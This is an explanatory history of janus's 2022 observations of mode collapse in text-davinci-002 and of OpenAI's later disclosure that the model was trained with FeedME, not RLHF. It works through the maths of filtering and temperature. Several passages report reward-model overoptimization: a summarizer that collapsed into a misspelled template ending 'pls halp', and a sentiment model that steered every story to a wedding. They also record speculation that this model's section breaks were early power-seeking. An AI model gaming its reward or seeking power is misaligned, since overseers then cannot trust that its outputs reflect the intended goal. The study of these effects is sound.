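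The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that sometimes learns to produce only a few kinds of picture. janus used it to describe a language model's drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns.

### Near-identical answers to a silly question

The first example is the prompt "Are bugs real?" When janus sampled text-davinci-002 at temperature 1, the responses were nearly identical. They said that there is no one answer, that some people think one thing and some another, and that individuals must decide for themselves. They varied so little because the model gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%, as the colours in the Playground showed. davinci's responses to the same prompt varied widely. text-davinci-002 answered "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions with almost the same template.

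A commenter who repeated the experiment got a less dramatic result. With only "Are bugs real?" in the prompt, the first word was "Yes" 38% of the time and "There", as in "There is no simple answer", 36% of the time. Another 12% of responses were "Bugs are real." The model gave a plain yes about half the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. When the commenter added a request to answer clearly and concisely, the share of plain answers rose above 95%. A second commenter reproduced the 36% figure for "There", having guessed from the post that it would be closer to 90%.

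Even if the remaining 14% of the probability had all gone to a single word, the first word's entropy would have been 1.8 bits, more than the 1.5 bits of model A in the colour table. The model could begin in several ways but varied little after the first word. So janus was right that the model was highly confident in the later tokens, but a reader could easily have overestimated how often the evasive answer appeared.

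janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to a pattern in its fine-tuning data, probably tactful answers to controversial questions. A commenter later made a similar suggestion. "There is no one answer" is a sensible reply to "Are ghosts real?", and the model may have extended it to questions that only look similar. It did so unevenly. "Are people real?" got an opening "Yes" only about 20% of the time, while the model had no doubts about bananas, cows and mammals.

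### A story that kept ending the same way

Overfitting seemed a poor explanation for the next example. janus asked text-davinci-002 to continue a greentext, a story told in short single lines in the style of the message board 4chan, with a narrator called "anon". In this one, anon is a lawyer hired by Google's language model LaMDA through Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient. In sample after sample, anon left when the story had hardly started. janus restarted the story from a slightly later point and got essentially the same ending. The endings differed mainly in the Google employee's reaction, which was usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and once "crestfallen".

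OpenAI's contractors had probably never written or rated 4chan stories about language models with lawyers, so the model was unlikely to have memorized this ending during fine-tuning. janus concluded that mode collapse spreads to text unlike the training examples, and took this as a hint that a fairly small amount of RLHF had changed how the model worked.

janus described the contrast with davinci in terms of possible worlds. A prompt fixes only part of a situation, and each completion from a base model fills in the rest differently, including facts about the past that the prompt left open. Sampling davinci many times therefore gives many incompatible stories. text-davinci-002 gave almost no probability to most continuations that fitted the prompt perfectly well. On prompts like these, janus thought, it resembled a goal-directed agent more than a simulator of possible worlds, though janus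 did not claim to know what the resemblance meant.

The greentext is weaker evidence than it looks. One commenter pointed out that the story had reached a line in which somebody claims to have been kidding, which leaves few sensible continuations. Another got decent greentexts at temperature 1 by starting the prompt with "Write a long greentext". janus also had no count of how often davinci would end the same story with anon leaving. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a re-test from March 2023, found that davinci did so in six of ten completions at the low temperature of 0.3.

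### Random numbers and a loaded die

The random-number experiments, some of which Ian McKenzie ran, allow a cleaner comparison because the correct probabilities are known. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the first words of the reply, so that the next token would be the number. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97.

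An ideal generator would give each of the 101 integers a probability of about 1%, for an entropy of 6.7 bits. janus tried many wordings of the prompt and found that text-davinci-002 usually put 97, 33 or 42 first, with a probability that ranged from about 10% to 70%, so the degree of collapse depended heavily on the wording. At 10%, the entropy can still be as high as 6.4 bits, so the bias is mild. At 70%, the entropy is at most 2.9 bits. Small changes to a prompt usually left text-davinci-002's top number in place but could reorder the rest, whereas they hardly affected davinci. Asking explicitly for a *random* number evened out both models' probabilities.

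janus saw a possible flaw in the test. The prompt did not say how the person answering had come up with the number, and people are bad at choosing numbers at random, so a model that accurately imitated a person would also be biased. janus therefore wrote prompts in which somebody merely reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. A commenter who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave more than 73% to six, which should come up about 17% of the time.

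One kind of prompt restored the variety. When janus wrote the prompt as a Python interpreter session in which a command returns a random number, text-davinci-002 gave flatter probabilities than davinci did. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. So the fine-tuned model could still produce nearly even probabilities, but only for some kinds of text.

One of the longer comments tried to explain the exception by distinguishing uncertainty about who is speaking from uncertainty about a chance event. It argued that a base model has to infer from the prompt what sort of person wrote it, and that fine-tuning on the ratings of one group of contractors removes that uncertainty because the speaker is always the same helpful assistant. The output of a Python command does not depend on who is speaking, so uncertainty about it should survive fine-tuning. The explanation fits the Python result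 but not the die result, since a roll is also a chance event and text-davinci-002 gave results as if the die were loaded.

In a footnote, janus doubted that davinci was the base model of text-davinci-002 and thought code-davinci-002 more likely, which OpenAI later confirmed. A difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 might therefore have come from the different base model rather than from fine-tuning. For random numbers, janus found that code-davinci-002's predictions were typically very similar to davinci's, and that neither model's ranking of the numbers appeared to correlate with text-davinci-002's. This makes fine-tuning the likelier cause of text-davinci-002's preference for 97. For the bugs question and the greentext, janus reported only a comparison between text-davinci-002 and davinci.

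### Two tests against a simple drop in temperature

When janus described these results, some people replied that fine-tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, some higher temperature would have restored the base model's probabilities. Model A, for example, assigns "blue" 66.7% at a temperature of 0.5, and applying a temperature of 2 to those probabilities gives back the original 50%, 25% and 25%.

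janus tried two. At 1.4, text-davinci-002's responses to the bugs question hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon degenerated into nonsense, but until an unlikely token derailed the text, the model still kept close to the template about there being no universal answer. janus saw no setting at which the responses became varied and stayed sensible.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that at every step the template's next token has a probability of 99.99% and a hundred nonsensical tokens share the other 0.01% equally. At a temperature of 1, a run of twenty tokens stays on the template 99.8% of the time. At 1.4 it does so 90% of the time, and at 1.9 only 26% of the time. Raising the temperature mostly adds nonsense, because no sensible alternative has enough probability to benefit.

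Simple sharpening cannot explain both the template and the nonsense at 1.9, even if it was too strong for the API's maximum temperature of 2 to reverse. If fine-tuning had multiplied all the base model's logits by ten, for example, a temperature of 1.9 would have been equivalent to sampling the base model at 0.19, which does not produce nonsense of this kind. The random numbers are also evidence against simple sharpening, because temperature never changes the order in which a model ranks tokens, and text-davinci-002 ranked 97 first where davinci and, typically, code-davinci-002 did not.

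janus also considered deleting the extremely likely tokens and rescaling the others. Most of the runner-up tokens were reasonable words whose probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, so in some cases this might have worked. As a general fix it fails, because a token is often almost certain for good reason, such as when it completes a word. A program would have to know which certainties were justified, and that requires knowing what the probabilities should have been.

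The other test was to alter a response partway through and see how the model continued. janus started with text-davinci-002's temperature-0 response to a version of the bugs question. The response ended by saying that it is up to the individual to decide. When janus replaced one word in an early sentence and let the model continue from there, the new text accommodated the change and ended with the same thought in slightly different words. Next, janus altered the second sentence to say that some people believed in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model worked this in too, and its last sentence matched the original word for word.

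janus called such endings attractors, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. Most small changes led back to the template after a detour just long enough for the text to make sense. One of the later changes did lead somewhere else, to the conclusion that bugs are probably real, but even there the model gave its tokens very high probabilities. janus had found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

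This test can detect behavior that measurements of single tokens miss. A model could have several likely tokens at each step and still always reach the same conclusion, or be nearly certain at each step and reach a new conclusion whenever somebody changed a word. However, janus showed only a handful of hand-made edits to answers to one question, and did not report how often the model returned to its ending. The form of the answer may also explain part of the result. One commenter noted that the second statement always contrasted with the first and that neither affected the last. An essay that gives two opinions and then leaves the matter to the reader can keep the same ending with almost any opinion in the middle.

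Collapse was most likely with questions and instructions, which OpenAI's fine-tuning probably covered. It was also common where the model could repeat or adapt earlier text. If a prompt contained a summary, text-davinci-002 strongly tended to repeat it nearly verbatim, while davinci did not. Examples in the prompt could prevent collapse. Riley Goodside, known for his prompt experiments, had posted a series of GPT-3's failed attempts to describe the shapes of letters, all of which rearranged the same rectangles and lines. janus guessed that the model was text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions from it after supplying examples that each described a letter in a different way. Nobody established that davinci could do better without examples, and when a commenter tried, it only produced more questions.

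### Models that OpenAI had optimized too far

janus then turned to models that really had come from training against a reward model. The best documented is in an appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where OpenAI printed samples from a summarization model that it had deliberately overoptimized. The model had started as an ordinary supervised model, fine-tuned to write summaries of posts from the website Reddit. After too much optimization against the reward model, it put almost any post into one peculiar template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees", the invented word "thoghtwise" and a closing "pls halp". Since the starting model had learned from normal summaries, the template must have come from the reinforcement learning.

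janus also turned these samples into a prompt that paired normal summaries with overoptimized ones, and joked that a language model could do reinforcement learning from the prompt alone. A commenter objected that this was ordinary learning from examples. The objection matters for the argument about text-davinci-002, because it means that a model can pick up a collapsed style by imitation, without a reward model of its own.

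The other example is an anecdote janus had heard from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano's team had accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its completions ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the story got there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The team had tested only prompts from fiction and, as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated further. Janus introduced this second-hand account as "something like this".

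text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while the sentiment model had one for all of them. janus suggested that the separate attractors might merge as optimization continues. A commenter gave a simpler explanation. The sentiment reward depended only on how positive the completion was, so the same completion could be best for every prompt. text-davinci-002's training rewarded answers that suited the request, and different requests have different best answers. This explanation needs no merging, and it accounts for the difference even if OpenAI had optimized both models equally hard.

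janus also wondered whether the section break was an early form of power-seeking, since it freed the model from the constraints of the existing story and left it more options. A commenter was sceptical, because a model that earns reward only for a single completion has no reason to value anything that comes after it. Without data on how often the breaks occurred, neither side could go further.

### Should an assistant spread its probability?

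Most of janus's examples count as defects only if the model should behave like a base model. A commenter on *Mysteries of mode collapse* rejected that standard because OpenAI wanted text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, and did not need it to sample from possible worlds. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model assigns it 80% probability, a base model should reply "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. A good assistant should reply "Probably" every time, which is more useful even though its answers have zero entropy. Users of base models often lower the temperature to get one sensible answer, and fine-tuning can achieve this without the odd behaviour that low temperatures cause.

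On this view, even the greentext can be explained without a new kind of algorithm. During fine-tuning, the model learns to give the answer it would give at temperature 0 wherever possible, because that answer is most likely to be right, and it then does the same on unfamiliar prompts. The commenter granted that the fine-tuning did something slightly more complicated, since the model avoided some of the problems a base model has at temperature 0.

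The same commenter listed several drawbacks. Some users want variety, so they can choose among several drafts or take a majority vote over several attempts at a reasoning problem. text-davinci-002 was also probably not good enough to output "Probably" at the right times, and would tend to output "Yes" every time instead. A user can recover a base model's confidence from its log-probabilities, but after this kind of training the log-probabilities no longer measure confidence. Researchers may also want plausible continuations of a text, or want to study the base model itself. The commenter proposed that OpenAI offer both kinds of model.

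This reading explains the model's low entropy on factual questions better than on random numbers. A strong bias toward 97 does not help a user who asks for a random number, and the commenter thought OpenAI should be interested in fixing the model's trouble with randomizing. Simulated die rolls that come up six 73% of the time are also wrong by the assistant's own standard. The rival reading therefore shows that low entropy is not in itself a fault, but it leaves some of janus's examples unexplained.

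### Why narrowness looked like reinforcement learning

janus had taken both the model's overconfidence and its attractors as signs of RLHF. The model kept steering back to one conclusion, which suggested that it had been trained on scores for whole answers, as with a reward model, and not just on one token at a time.

The commenter who had defended narrow answers also described how RLHF might produce the random-number result. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt and has no information about the model's other answers, so it cannot penalize the model for answering 97 too often. Ideally it would give all 101 numbers equal rewards, and the model would keep its original probabilities. But reward models have small accidental errors, and the KL-penalized objective can magnify them. Suppose the starting model gives every number the same probability, and the reward for 97 is too high by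 0.3. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the best solution gives 97 a probability of 17%, and with β = 0.05 it gives 80%. The commenter thought that a model might need orders of magnitude more human labels to learn to randomize properly.

This explains how RLHF *could* have narrowed text-davinci-002. To infer that it *had*, janus also needed a reason to think that other training methods would not, but supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model. If a contractor's example answer to a request for a random number is 97, a model trained on it repeatedly will learn to give 97 the highest probability, even though no rater preferred it to another number. Supervised fine-tuning also usually lacks a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later made that point in favour of RLHF, whose KL penalty limits how much entropy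 the model can lose.

The overoptimized models could not fill the gap either. They were extreme cases of RLHF, optimized much further than OpenAI would want in a product. They showed that RLHF can lead to collapse, but gave no evidence of how often supervised fine-tuning does. A fairer test would have compared text-davinci-002 with an instruction-following model trained without a reward model. The API offered a candidate, davinci-instruct-beta, which OpenAI had probably trained on demonstrations alone, but janus's published comparisons were with base models.

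### The correction of 19 November

On 19 November, eleven days after the post appeared, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to janus, "multiple credible sources" had provided evidence that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus did not name the sources or describe the evidence. The same day, janus had also found footnote B of OpenAI's January announcement, which mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method.

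The footnote's wording alone was consistent with another version of RLHF, but the sources' evidence ruled that out. janus concluded from both that the unknown method used the same human feedback data but differed too much from RLHF to count as RLHF.

The observations could not have revealed the mistake, since all of them were compatible with RLHF. Commenters on the post did not catch it either. They checked the probabilities, questioned the greentext and disputed janus's talk of goals, but many of them also explained in detail how RLHF must have caused the effect. One commenter came closest by dividing OpenAI's RLHF procedure into its stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, and asking which stage contributed most to the collapse. The post's acknowledgements thank people at OpenAI and Anthropic for useful discussions, but this does not show that any of them knew how OpenAI had trained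 the model or had read the title before publication.

janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title and put a correction at the top of the post, but did not rewrite the rest. Readers were to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text named RLHF as the training method of text-davinci-002. The copy that Conjecture hosts, still dated 8 November, carries the same notice. The substitution works for the descriptions of what text-davinci-002 did, which janus rightly said stand on their own. It works less well for the general claims, such as the statement that RLHF models are sharply biased toward certain random numbers, since text-davinci-002 was the only fine-tuned model whose numbers the post showed.

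janus did not conclude that RLHF was harmless. The summaries and the wedding parties still showed collapse in models trained against a reward model, so the change was that some other method could evidently cause it too. The person who had selected the post for LessWrong's list of curated posts, praising it for showing what RLHF does to language models, added a note that the claim had turned out not to be true of RLHF. With that knowledge, the curator would probably not have selected it, though it was still an interesting post.

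The correction did not explain how OpenAI had trained the model instead. janus guessed from the footnote's wording that the method was not very different from RLHF, and thought the shared feedback data supported the earlier suspicion that OpenAI had trained the model on judgements of whole answers. The suspicion was partly right. OpenAI's model index identified the method as FeedME, which used raters' scores to choose which answers the model would imitate.

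## The model index for researchers and the training method it disclosed

janus's correction left a "mystery method" where RLHF had been. By the end of November 2022 OpenAI had named the method, FeedME, on a documentation page titled "Model index for researchers". OpenAI also disclosed there that it had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002 and not on davinci. Either fact alone would have spoiled the usual comparison of text-davinci-002 with davinci as a test of what RLHF does.

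### When the index appeared

Later accounts disagree about when OpenAI published the index. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, the participant who accused the company of lying dated it to October 2022, while another forum commenter called it new documentation from late November. The evidence favours November, at least for the training methods. On 19 November, janus knew of nothing that OpenAI had published about the method except footnote B. A comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then announced that OpenAI had "just released" a description, which listed FeedME for text-davinci-002 and PPO for text-davinci-003. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only in the last days of November, so a page that covered it can hardly date from October.

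The index was probably online by 30 November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the "GPT-3.5 series", which had finished training in early 2022, and linked to a page about the series. That page was almost certainly the index, because a user's notebook entry, *GPT-3.5*, copies OpenAI's description of the series under the index's address. On 6 December, AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) described GPT-3.5 as an update that OpenAI had not previously announced.

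The October date may be right for an earlier version of the page without the training methods, though no copy of such a version has been found. The difference matters little to the dispute over OpenAI's candour. OpenAI explained its method about ten months after the announcement of 27 January, and by then customers had been using text-davinci-002 for more than eight months.

### Names, methods and papers

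OpenAI has since removed the index, so its content survives in an archived copy, in quotations and in translations. The copies are not all of one date. Some include gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a chat model of March 2023, so OpenAI edited the page after it first appeared. The entries on training amount to this:

| API name | Training method | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT on human demonstrations | Not stated |
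| text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001 | FeedME | Not stated |
| code-davinci-002 | None after pretraining | It is itself a base model |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | code-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a reward model fitted to human comparisons | Not stated, but "an improvement on text-davinci-002" |

OpenAI described every model in the table except code-davinci-002 as a variant of InstructGPT, so the name covered three training methods (SFT, PPO and FeedME). OpenAI said it trained the SFT and PPO models with methods similar to those in the InstructGPT paper. FeedME does not appear in that paper.

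A separate table matched models from OpenAI's papers to their closest equivalents on the API.

| Model in the paper | Closest model on the API |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | davinci |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | curie |
| GPT-3, 1 billion | babbage |
| Codex, 12 billion | code-cushman-001 |
| Text-embedding models, 175 billion and 6 billion | text-similarity-davinci-001 and text-similarity-curie-001 |
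| Text-embedding model, 1.2 billion | None |
| Pretrained models of the summarization paper, 6.7, 2.7 and 1.3 billion | None |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion, SFT only | davinci-instruct-beta |
| InstructGPT, 175, 6 and 1.3 billion | None |

Seven of the fourteen models in the papers had no close match on the API, including the RLHF models from the InstructGPT paper. Researchers who had cited that paper for text-davinci-002 could now read that the API had no equivalent of those models. Copies of the index from 2023, after text-davinci-003 had come out, still listed no match for them.

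The table also settled most of EleutherAI's guesses about model sizes. It confirmed 175 billion parameters for davinci and 6.7 billion for curie, and listed babbage at a rounded 1 billion, where EleutherAI had estimated 1.3 billion. But size alone could not identify a model, because OpenAI matched one GPT-3 model of 6.7 billion parameters to curie and listed another of the same size, from the summarization paper, as having no match. OpenAI also cautioned that even the matched models might differ subtly from those in the papers, enough to prevent exact replication.

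### The change of base model

OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. It called code-davinci-002 a base model suited to pure code completion, and text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model based on it. So the company's leading model for following instructions in prose was a fine-tuned version of a model it sold for writing code. Its name suggested instead that it descended from the original GPT-3 model, davinci, because it included that word and continued the numbering of text-davinci-001.

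The new base model explains why the training data ran to June 2021 instead of October 2019, the one clue that outsiders had noticed in the spring. Kojima and colleagues had measured a gain of about 60 points from davinci to text-davinci-002. Because the base model had changed, that gain could have come from pretraining on newer text and code, from the fine-tuning, or from both.

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher would have to compare text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002. People were slow to recognize this. The comment that announced the index proposed a systematic comparison of davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF, but omitted code-davinci-002, which the index had just identified as the base model. In a later discussion of why ChatGPT had caused such excitement, a developer who used the API most days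 reported that the big improvement in quality had come between davinci and text-davinci-002. Another participant pointed out that davinci was not the newer model's base. The developer's impression may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from fine-tuning or pretraining.

Brief wording caused other misreadings. *GPT is something really wide*, an explainer for general readers, correctly reported that the 001 models and text-davinci-002 were trained on human-labelled data and the best completions from OpenAI's models. But it described text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned "with text data from" code-davinci-002, as if the code model had supplied the examples rather than, as OpenAI described it, the starting weights.

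### text-davinci-003

text-davinci-003 was the first instruction-following model on the API that OpenAI publicly identified as the product of reinforcement learning against a reward model. It came out about ten months after the announcement that had led people to expect such a model. In The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a news report on the release, Jan Leike of OpenAI called it largely equivalent to the InstructGPT models, though not identical. Here "InstructGPT" must mean the paper's models, and the difference in base model is one reason why they could not be identical. The Decoder also quoted the view that the model scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the base model beneath it.

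Comparing text-davinci-002, a FeedME model, with text-davinci-003, a PPO model, gave outsiders only a weak test of the two training methods, for two reasons. OpenAI wrote that it generally used the best datasets available when it trained a model, so even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. OpenAI also did not say which model it had started from when it trained text-davinci-003 with PPO. It could have been text-davinci-002, another FeedME model or one trained on demonstrations alone. *GPT is something really wide* states that text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 refined with PPO, but OpenAI had only called it "an improvement". Commenters also wondered whether OpenAI had given text-davinci-003 further pretraining. It is therefore unknown how much of any measured difference between the two models came from PPO.

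Press accounts also said more about ChatGPT's origins than OpenAI had. AIwire reported that the chatbot was based on text-davinci-003, whereas OpenAI had written only that it came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. The same OpenAI post compared a sample ChatGPT reply with one labelled "InstructGPT", without giving an API name. The index listed six models under that label, trained in three different ways, so readers could not tell which one had written the reply.

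### How FeedME works

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI's one-line definition, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model samples rated 7 out of 7, implies four steps:

1. Contractors write example answers to prompts, as they did for the paper's SFT models.
2. Existing models answer prompts, and contractors score each answer for overall quality.
3. OpenAI keeps the answers that scored 7 and drops the others.
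4. OpenAI fine-tunes a model to predict, token by token, the demonstrations and the kept answers. For text-davinci-002 it began from code-davinci-002.

OpenAI also described the FeedME models as "distilling the best completions from all of our models". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of others.

This explains footnote B, where OpenAI wrote that the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the paper's models. If so, the contractors must have scored answers one at a time as well as ranking them. RLHF uses the rankings to train a reward model, while FeedME uses the scores to filter answers. "Slightly different" was a fair description of the data work but not of the training, because FeedME has no reward model or reinforcement learning step.

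When training doesn't use a reward model, a person has read and approved every model-written answer in the training set. In RLHF, a reward model scores the answers instead, without this check. A contractor would be very unlikely to give a 7 to one of Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimized summaries, which ended in phrases like "pls halp".

However, the filter discards a great deal. Answers rated 6 have no effect on the new model, just like answers rated 1. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) raised this objection to methods that depend on hand-picked model answers in their paper on Chain of Hindsight, a technique they developed to learn from both good and bad answers. They also criticized reinforcement learning, which they said depends on imperfect reward functions and is extremely hard to optimize. OpenAI's word "easy" suggests that the difficulty of optimization mattered to the company, but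 it did not explain why it had chosen FeedME for its products while it was writing a paper about RLHF.

### Who wrote the answers rated 7

A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* noticed that the definition didn't say what kind of model had generated the samples, and asked Leike on Twitter. Leike answered, "A mix of previously trained models", and added that probably very few samples, if any, came from base models.

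So most of the model-written examples came from models that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. Leike did not say how. The commenter listed RLHF models, models fine-tuned only on human writing, earlier FeedME models, or something else. If an RLHF model that already had the same attractors had written the samples, it would make sense to say that RLHF had shaped the behaviour and supervised fine-tuning had only cloned it. The obvious test was to look for the behaviour in the models that wrote the samples, but outsiders did not know which models those were.

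There is some reason to suspect that RLHF models wrote part of the text used to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had RLHF models by January 2022, when it announced their results, and "all of our models", read literally, includes them. But OpenAI used that phrase for the whole FeedME group, some of which it had probably trained earlier, and a general phrase in a short documentation page is weak evidence about one dataset. The disclosure establishes that OpenAI did not apply reinforcement learning to text-davinci-002 itself, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning had shaped the text that the model learned to imitate.

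### What repeated filtering does

An idealized example shows why the history of the samples matters. Suppose every answer to a prompt is one of three kinds, A, B or C, and the starting model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The share of answers that contractors rate 7 is 10% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C.

Out of 1,000 sampled answers, 50 of kind A, 60 of kind B and 80 of kind C pass the filter. A new model that imitates these 190 answers perfectly will write A 26% of the time, B 32% and C 42%. The new model then writes the next 1,000 answers, which are filtered in the same way and used for another round of training, and the cycle repeats.

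| Rounds of filtering and imitation | A | B | C | Entropy | Share of answers that would earn a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits | 19% |
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 1.56 bits | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 24% | 65% | 1.23 bits | 32% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 82% | 0.81 bits | 36% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 95.3% | 0.29 bits | 39% |

One round slightly raises the entropy because the raters prefer the kind of answer that the starting model rarely gave. If they had preferred the most common kind, with the chances reversed to 40%, 20% and 10%, one round would have lowered the entropy to 1.09 bits. After five rounds with the original chances, the model is close to collapse, even though no step used a reward model and every surviving answer had a perfect score.

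The connection with RLHF is exact in this idealized case. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of an answer y, and q(y) for the chance that y earns a 7. Filtering multiplies each answer's share by q(y), and rescaling makes the shares add up to one, so after k rounds

p_k(y) = p₀(y) · q(y)^k / Z

The KL-penalized objective of RLHF has the optimum p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. If the reward r(y) is log q(y) and the penalty coefficient β is 1/k, then e^(r(y)/β) equals q(y)^k, and the optimum is the same distribution that k rounds of filtering produce. One round gives the optimum at β = 1, and five rounds give the optimum at β = 0.2.

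Contractors whose comparisons roughly follow their chances of giving each answer a 7 would produce a reward close to the log q in this equivalence. Under the formula that OpenAI used to fit its reward models, a reward of log q means that a contractor who compares a C answer with an A answer will prefer C with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

The effects of rounds also add up across the two methods. If a model is already at the RLHF optimum for β = 1/4 and contractors filter its answers once, a model trained to imitate the answers they keep will be at the optimum for β = 1/5. Its outputs would be as narrow as those of a strongly optimized RLHF model, but the index would correctly list it as a product of supervised fine-tuning. Training on answers from a mixture of models gives a result in between. If half the kept answers had come from the starting model and half from a model after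 four rounds, the new model's entropy would be 1.20 bits, close to the figure for two rounds.

Real training differs from the example in important ways. No model imitates perfectly, the contractors' demonstrations add answers that no model wrote, and PPO does not reach the optimum of its objective. A real reward model also makes mistakes that human raters would not, which the equivalence leaves out. The example also depends on the raters being inconsistent. If they gave a 7 to every B and C answer and to no A answer, the first round would produce 60% B and 40% C, and later rounds would change nothing. Repeated filtering drives a model towards a single kind of answer only when some acceptable answers are more likely to get a 7 than others.

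How much FeedME differs from RLHF depends on how many generations of rated answers lie behind the training data, and OpenAI did not disclose that number. Based on Leike's reply, most of the samples probably had at least one earlier generation behind them, but it is unclear whether there were several. The evidence therefore doesn't show that text-davinci-002 had been through many rounds.

### Narrow and wide senses of RLHF

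Whether text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model depends partly on what the term means. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses it narrowly, only for reinforcement learning guided by people's rankings of model outputs. OpenAI's index makes the same distinction, treating PPO as a separate method from SFT and FeedME. In this narrow sense, text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model.

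Some researchers use "RLHF" for any training that rewards a model according to human judgement, and teaching has encouraged this broad use. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course, makes instruction tuning the first step of "the RLHF pipeline" and covers it together with reward models and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling means generating several answers, keeping the best and fine-tuning on them. FeedME also fine-tuned on the best answers, but contractors picked them, whereas rejection sampling usually uses a reward model.

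After the index came out, researchers on the same forum argued about whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning. The case in favour is that a developer who repeatedly samples answers, labels them and trains the model on the best ones is steering the model towards high reward. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, samples an answer from the model and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for an answer rated 7 and 0 for any other, this adjustment is the same as one step of supervised fine-tuning on the answers rated 7.

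The identity holds only while the answers come from the model being trained. According to Leike, FeedME's answers came from a mix of earlier models, so the new model imitated a fixed set that its own behaviour could not influence. This is the strongest reason to call FeedME supervised learning. Those who favour the wider definition had repeated rounds in mind, and if OpenAI did repeat them, that definition fits the whole sequence of models better than the last model alone.

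Another objection to calling imitation of the best samples reinforcement learning concerned credit for individual steps. Suppose an agent has seen three routes, one from place 2 to a high reward, one from place 1 to a medium reward, and one from place 1 through place 2 to a low reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each place, will quickly learn that the best route from place 1 runs through place 2 to the high reward, although the agent has never taken it. Imitating the best routes seen so far cannot combine parts of different routes this way without more exploration. But REINFORCE has the same limitation, and most people call it reinforcement learning, so the objection relies on an awkward definition.

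The participant who raised it ended by suggesting that the label matters less than three separate properties: whether the model trains on its own fresh outputs, whether the method assigns credit to single steps, and whether training converges on one best answer. These properties are more useful for studying mode collapse than settling the terminology. In its last step of training, text-davinci-002 did not train on its own fresh outputs, and the method did not assign credit to single steps. Whether training converged on one best answer depends on the history of the samples, which OpenAI did not disclose.

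### What OpenAI left out, and the removal of the page

In the index, OpenAI named the training method but did not describe the data. It gave no figures for the number of prompts, the balance between demonstrations and rated samples, or the number of answers the contractors had rejected, and it did not name the models whose answers it had used. It published no parameter counts for code-davinci-002 or the models built on it, so the usual "175B" for text-davinci-002 remained a guess from the name. It also did not say which base models the 001 series used, although the series' training data ended in October 2019, which points to the original GPT-3 models.

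The index omitted two of the smallest models, ada and text-ada-001, and commenters noticed at once that OpenAI had not explained how it trained them. This hardly mattered for ada, which was one of the four original GPT-3 names. text-ada-001 was very likely trained with FeedME, like the other three models in its series, but the index does not establish this.

OpenAI's general documentation still directed researchers to the index in the summer of 2023. By then the company's list of current models also described text-davinci-002 as similar in capability to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the index is not the only source for the central disclosure. OpenAI later took the index down, and nobody seems to have recorded when. Researchers who want to know what a 2022 API name referred to now depend on a copy saved in a public web archive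 and on passages quoted elsewhere.

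## February 2023 to 2026: identifying a model from its outputs alone

In its index, OpenAI stated that code-davinci-002 was the base model of text-davinci-002. In February 2023 janus published a test that let outsiders check such claims through the API, using a few tokens that GPT-3 models handle strangely. Other researchers have since built statistical tests of whether an API serves the model it advertises.

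### Tokens that GPT-3 had hardly seen

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described a set of tokens that cause odd failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. One is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When asked to repeat it, GPT-3 models wrote something else, and some wrote the same wrong word nearly every time.

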